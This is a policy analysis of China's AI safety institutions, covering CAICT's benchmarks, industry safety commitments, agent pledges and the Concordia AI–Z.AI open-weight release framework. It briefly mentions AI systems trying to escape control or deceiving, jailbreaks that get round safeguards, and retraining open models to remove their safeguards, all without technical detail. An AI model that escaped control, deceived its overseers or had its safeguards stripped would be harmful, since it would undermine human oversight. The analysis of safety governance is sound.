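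Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July 2026 and reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is a good reason not to rely on the reassuring results of 2025. But an index combines many scores into one number, and the new version may include new tests, so a tripled index doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become three times as likely.

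Concordia AI's platform overlaps heavily with Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which is unsurprising given their shared framework. Shanghai AI Lab covers more kinds of risk and develops remedies, while Concordia AI reports more often. Of the five organisations, these two come closest to dividing the work between them.

### BAAI and Tsinghua

BAAI is better known for its meetings, but it also runs tests. By 2024, its FlagEval platform was testing for a frontier risk and political compliance in the same category, more than a year before CAICT added its own frontier category.

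AI Frontiers calls Tsinghua a top producer of safety research, but the work comes from several units rather than a single programme. Andrew Yao's team wrote the security framework for OpenClaw with Ant Group and also works on automated safety testing. Zhang and colleagues, a group of six that includes two Tsinghua researchers, argue in their paper that regulators should make developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt frontier safety policies, which set out what a developer will do if a model gains a dangerous ability. They argue that these policies would fit into China's existing system for emergencies, which begins with prevention and early warning.

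The paper draws on both CAICT's coding test and the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Researchers at Tsinghua evidently read what the others publish, but they could do this without direct contact.

Tsinghua professor Zhang Yaqin said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium". He expected truly autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years, according to AI Safety in China.

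### Why CAICT ranked loss of control lower

In a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Serious harms that occur in current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) was a medium-low priority because CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term.

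This is a reasonable way for a testing body to plan its work. CAICT has limited staff and many companies to deal with, and it can measure malicious code today far more easily than whether a future system would try to escape. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But its ranking depends too much on likelihood. A small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a near-certain small loss. Safeguards also take years to develop, so if CAICT waited until loss of control looked likely, it might have too little time to prepare.

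CAICT also did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the report, although its head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them at WAIC four months earlier. This omission is harder to defend. Someone could misuse a model to help make such weapons long before anyone builds general AI, so the argument about low near-term likelihood does not obviously apply.

CAICT also compared Chinese and foreign safety tests. It found that the methods were similar, but that foreign testers put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers put more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers, and found that 6% of these passages touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security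 risk".

Much of this emphasis comes from Chinese law. To pass the state's review of generative AI, companies must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values". They need compliance tests to do business, but nobody yet requires them to test for loss of control. CAICT's description fits its own past work better than that of Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI, which deals mainly with frontier risks.

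Less than three months after the report, version 2.0 of the benchmark brought CAICT closer to the other organisations by formally adding loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its testing, wherever these risks rank among its priorities. CAICT has yet to publish results, however, so the gap has narrowed more in what the benchmark covers than in demonstrated testing.

A later document, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), suggests how the two views could be combined. It was published in November and lists Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua among its contributors. It treats crime and misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and cautions that researchers do not yet understand what might trigger catastrophic risks. But for harms that would be widespread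 and hard to reverse, it recommends testing models before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down, which is close to the method of yellow and red lines. As with the 2025 report, a separate writing group drafted the text, so it doesn't prove that CAICT has changed its position.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

In July 2026 another body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building its own safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the need for a standard testing platform. CAICT's benchmark was more than two years old by then, so the criticism presumably applied to it too.

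The new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and to look for hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It promised to cover 31 risks in five categories. A 2025 national standard on generative AI services also has 31 categories of risk, ranging from harmful content and discrimination to unreliable service. The match is probably deliberate, in which case the centre is mainly building a test of compliance with that standard.

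CAICT already tests for harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. MIIT will therefore have two testing bodies, whose tests will probably overlap more with each other than with Shanghai AI Lab's.

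## Effects on companies and foreign partners

These safety tests and frameworks are mostly voluntary for Chinese developers, so their effect on companies depends largely on what the companies agree to do. CAICT has collected promises from many companies at once through AIIA, while Concordia AI has worked with one developer on more detailed rules, especially on when a model is too dangerous to release.

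### What 17 companies promised

AIIA launched the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. The text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six parts. Each company promises to:

- put someone in charge of safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks throughout a model's life
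- have experts attack its models to find weaknesses ("red teaming") before releasing or updating them
- protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks
- monitor the hardware and software its AI runs on, and plan for security incidents
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
- research the safety of newer technologies, such as agents and robots

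Much of this is ordinary good practice for a large software company. Under the first commitment, companies also define "realistic safety risk baselines", but each company chooses its own, and the text doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails to meet one. For large models, the testing commitment prioritizes general reasoning and uses such as healthcare, finance and law. The text doesn't mention weapons or help with cyberattacks.

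Developers at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 had made a more specific promise to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds and take protective measures if a threshold was crossed. According to Singer and colleagues, Zhipu signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. All three also signed the Chinese commitments.

AI Frontiers describes the Chinese pledges as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also found similarities, but noted that the Seoul pledges put more emphasis on thresholds. The difference matters because a company could keep all six Chinese pledges without deciding which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. In the second half of 2025, however, AI Frontiers reported that compliance with the stricter Seoul pledges was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese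 signatories had fulfilled them.

### The search for a compliance record

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. It also encouraged them to share their risk assessment methods, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on dangerous abilities. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

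The answers became public in July 2025 on a new website run by CAICT and AIIA. The site briefly summarized 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and not very informative about individual companies. In a January 2026 report on safety governance, CAICT counted 22 signatories and said that 18 companies had disclosed their practices in July. If all 18 were signatories, at least 13 of the original 17 took part, because only five companies had joined since. That is a good response to a voluntary request, but it doesn't show whether the companies kept their promises.

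This is the closest thing to a compliance record. No published assessment appears to examine whether any particular company tests its models as promised, and CAICT is not known to have publicly criticised or removed a signatory.

According to CAICT's January report, China Mobile had issued internal guidelines on AI risk, and Tencent and Alibaba had set up bodies to govern AI safety. All three companies had signed the commitments, but they might have taken these steps without them. Alibaba's rules for its products covered personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. But CAICT used OpenAI to show how a company decides which frontier risks are acceptable, probably because no Chinese company had published a comparable policy.

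CAICT observed that in large companies, a single business unit is usually responsible for AI safety and has trouble coordinating the others. So confirming that a company has a safety team, perhaps the easiest of its promises to check, may show little about who decides to release a model.

### Renewal in 2025 and the question of DeepSeek

Yu Xiaohui of CAICT presented the new version of the commitments at WAIC in July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and CCID. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) left the first five commitments almost unchanged. The sixth now covered the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define the frontier risks it was meant to prevent. A new seventh commitment dealt with international exchanges and public education.

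The five new signatories were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which are better known for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity than for frontier models. Moonshot AI was in neither group of signatories, although its Kimi K3 became one of the most discussed Chinese model releases of 2026.

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", but this isn't good evidence that DeepSeek had dropped its earlier promises. The website showed the five newcomers joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. CnAISDA's members, which are institutions and not AI companies, launched the new framework in their own name.

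The framework was also meant for readers abroad. Its English text describes self-discipline as critical to gaining "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese text refers only to the trust of society. CAICT later said that foreign colleagues at the conference had greatly appreciated the pledges. It promised further disclosure and testing, but no tests of whether signatories keep their pledges are public yet.

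### More promises about agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on the safety of AI agents. When OpenClaw alarmed the authorities soon after, AIIA concentrated on the cloud companies that host such programs. This was sensible because one cloud company can change the settings for many users. AI Safety in China reported that AIIA collected examples of good practice and ran security tests.

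The government followed in May with guidelines on agents from the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT. They aimed to promote both innovation and standardised use, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In July the China Internet Association, another industry body, released a pact on how agents handle personal information (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

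CAICT then led 20 organisations in launching a "self-discipline convention" on agents at the Wuzhen summit in November. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the founders. The convention's eight measures include stronger security and protection for users, but also compatibility between companies' agents and faster adoption by industry. The founding companies agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Because CAICT leads one of the main industry associations, it could oversee a convention it organised.

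Companies had three sets of voluntary promises about agents to sign in about nine months, two of them from CAICT or its alliance. There seems to be no public account of how the 13 companies carried out the February pledges. Unless somebody reports on how companies carry out their earlier promises, they can keep signing new ones with little consequence.

### One developer at a time

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) published a framework for open-weight frontier models. Five of its contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI.

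A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and fix mistakes, but it loses most of that control when it publishes the weights. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too risky in an open one. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from it, including by retraining it to remove its safeguards.

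The framework keeps the green, yellow and red zones that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab use. When developers place a model in a zone, they also weigh the danger against society's ability to withstand the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on synthetic DNA orders. The main difference is in the yellow zone, where the developer has to restrict the model before its weights are public, by releasing it in stages or only to vetted researchers. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer cannot recall it and has to rely on others to limit the damage.

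The framework is much more specific than the AI Safety Commitments because it connects a judgement about danger to a decision about release. But its thresholds are not numerical. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing everything together, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and uses it to cause harm.

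Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's practical example. Because of the risk of misuse, Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, who tested the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even a temporary delay is a real concession for a company that competes by giving its models away. But the release came about three months before the framework, so the framework partly describes something Z.AI had already done. Concordia AI may have influenced the release through earlier discussions, but that is unconfirmed. The framework consists of recommendations, and Z.AI has made no known promise to follow them in future releases.

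Z.AI was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledges, which makes it an unusually willing partner. DeepSeek or Alibaba might not agree to similar rules.

CAICT's connection to MIIT probably explains much of the difference between the two approaches. Companies have good reason to take part when a ministry's think tank invites them, and because the promises are vague, competitors with different products can all sign them. Concordia AI has no such influence and can work only with companies that want its help, but it can discuss specific models and decisions with them. In principle, CAICT could ask its 22 signatories to adopt thresholds that Concordia AI had worked out with one of them, but there is no public sign that it plans to do so.

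### What foreign partners gain

CnAISDA has made it easier for foreign institutes to know whom to contact. Singer and colleagues thought a clear point of contact could be useful even if the network added no new staff or research. But CnAISDA was not set up to test models, so foreign institutes that want to run joint tests still have to work with CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab or BAAI.

Zhou Bowen has suggested mutual recognition of tests, but CAICT's anonymised public results are an obstacle to this. A foreign institute could hardly accept a result without knowing which model and version CAICT tested and how. CAICT could share these details privately.

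In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts the technology that American companies and others under US jurisdiction can supply to it. The listing doesn't forbid all contact, but AI Frontiers points out that its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and that it will probably discourage people from working with BAAI at all. Discussing risk with BAAI is fairly safe legally, but sharing testing software might require legal advice.

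Singapore's government has worked with BAAI on red teaming, though it is unclear whether that work continued after the United States added BAAI to its Entity List. Britain's AI Security Institute has also approached Chinese organisations. Other governments can therefore work with the five organisations even when the US government won't, but they would do so without American experts and companies.

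Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard some support for broader cooperation at WAIC in July 2026. Several people suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues suggest that proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have better prospects than proposals about loss of control. Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement.

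Foreign partners also depend on Concordia AI's English newsletter, a main source on CAICT's request to signatories, the July 2025 disclosures and the February 2026 agent pledges. Concordia AI has a stake in what it reports, because its head sits on AIIA's safety committee and its work depends on access to Chinese institutions and companies. It called the original commitments the "strongest collective position yet" on safety by Chinese industry, but it also criticised the disclosures as generic and pointed out that CAICT had not scheduled tests for many of its new risk categories. Omission is probably a greater risk than favourable bias, since the newsletter may leave out private disagreements that Concordia AI could not report without losing access. The Z.AI framework needs particular care, because Concordia AI and the developer together describe the developer's good conduct.

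### Useful flexibility or unclear responsibility?

Singer and colleagues give the more favourable reading of the arrangement. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, they argue that a network lets China take part in international discussions without choosing one institution over the others or committing to strict rules at home. They expected CnAISDA's influence to come mostly through its members' higher standing. They also saw the AI Safety Commitments as evidence that ideas from abroad, in this case from Seoul, can gain acceptance in China without a treaty.

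Some later events fit this reading. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT gained leading positions in WG9. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke at WAIC about "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. But CnAISDA's members may not be responsible for these developments. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, thinks Chinese leaders are paying more attention because Chinese models are now close to the frontier and because China wants to be a credible leader abroad.

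In his part of the Asia Society collection, Paul Triolo goes further than Singer and colleagues. He sees a specialised system in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing and Beijing works out which risks matter and what the standards should be. He is partly right, but the division is less clear than he suggests, because CAICT, BAAI and Andrew Yao's team at Tsinghua all run tests from Beijing.

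Critics can point out that none of the five organisations clearly has the job of stopping a dangerous model. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The lab also develops its own models, so its competitors have a reason not to share their unreleased ones with it. CAICT mostly tests what companies choose to submit.

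The critics' other main complaint is that companies treat safety as a matter of compliance. Graylin found this attitude widespread among China's leading AI developers, and reported that regulators still cared most about political content and information security. Some people he spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving less computing power for safety tests. Testing does need computing power, but companies that want more chips have a reason to make this argument. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, a month after Graylin's visit, is a partial exception because the company's stated concern was dangerous misuse rather than political content, but it is only one release.

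The critics have the stronger case on company conduct so far. The network has kept the government's options open, as Singer and colleagues said it would, but CAICT was still launching voluntary pledges nearly two years after the first commitments. Relying on voluntary pledges mattered less when Chinese models were well behind the frontier. In July 2026 Lu described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest, while Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. If she is right, the government will have to decide who runs those tests and who can block a release, decisions the network has so far allowed it to avoid.
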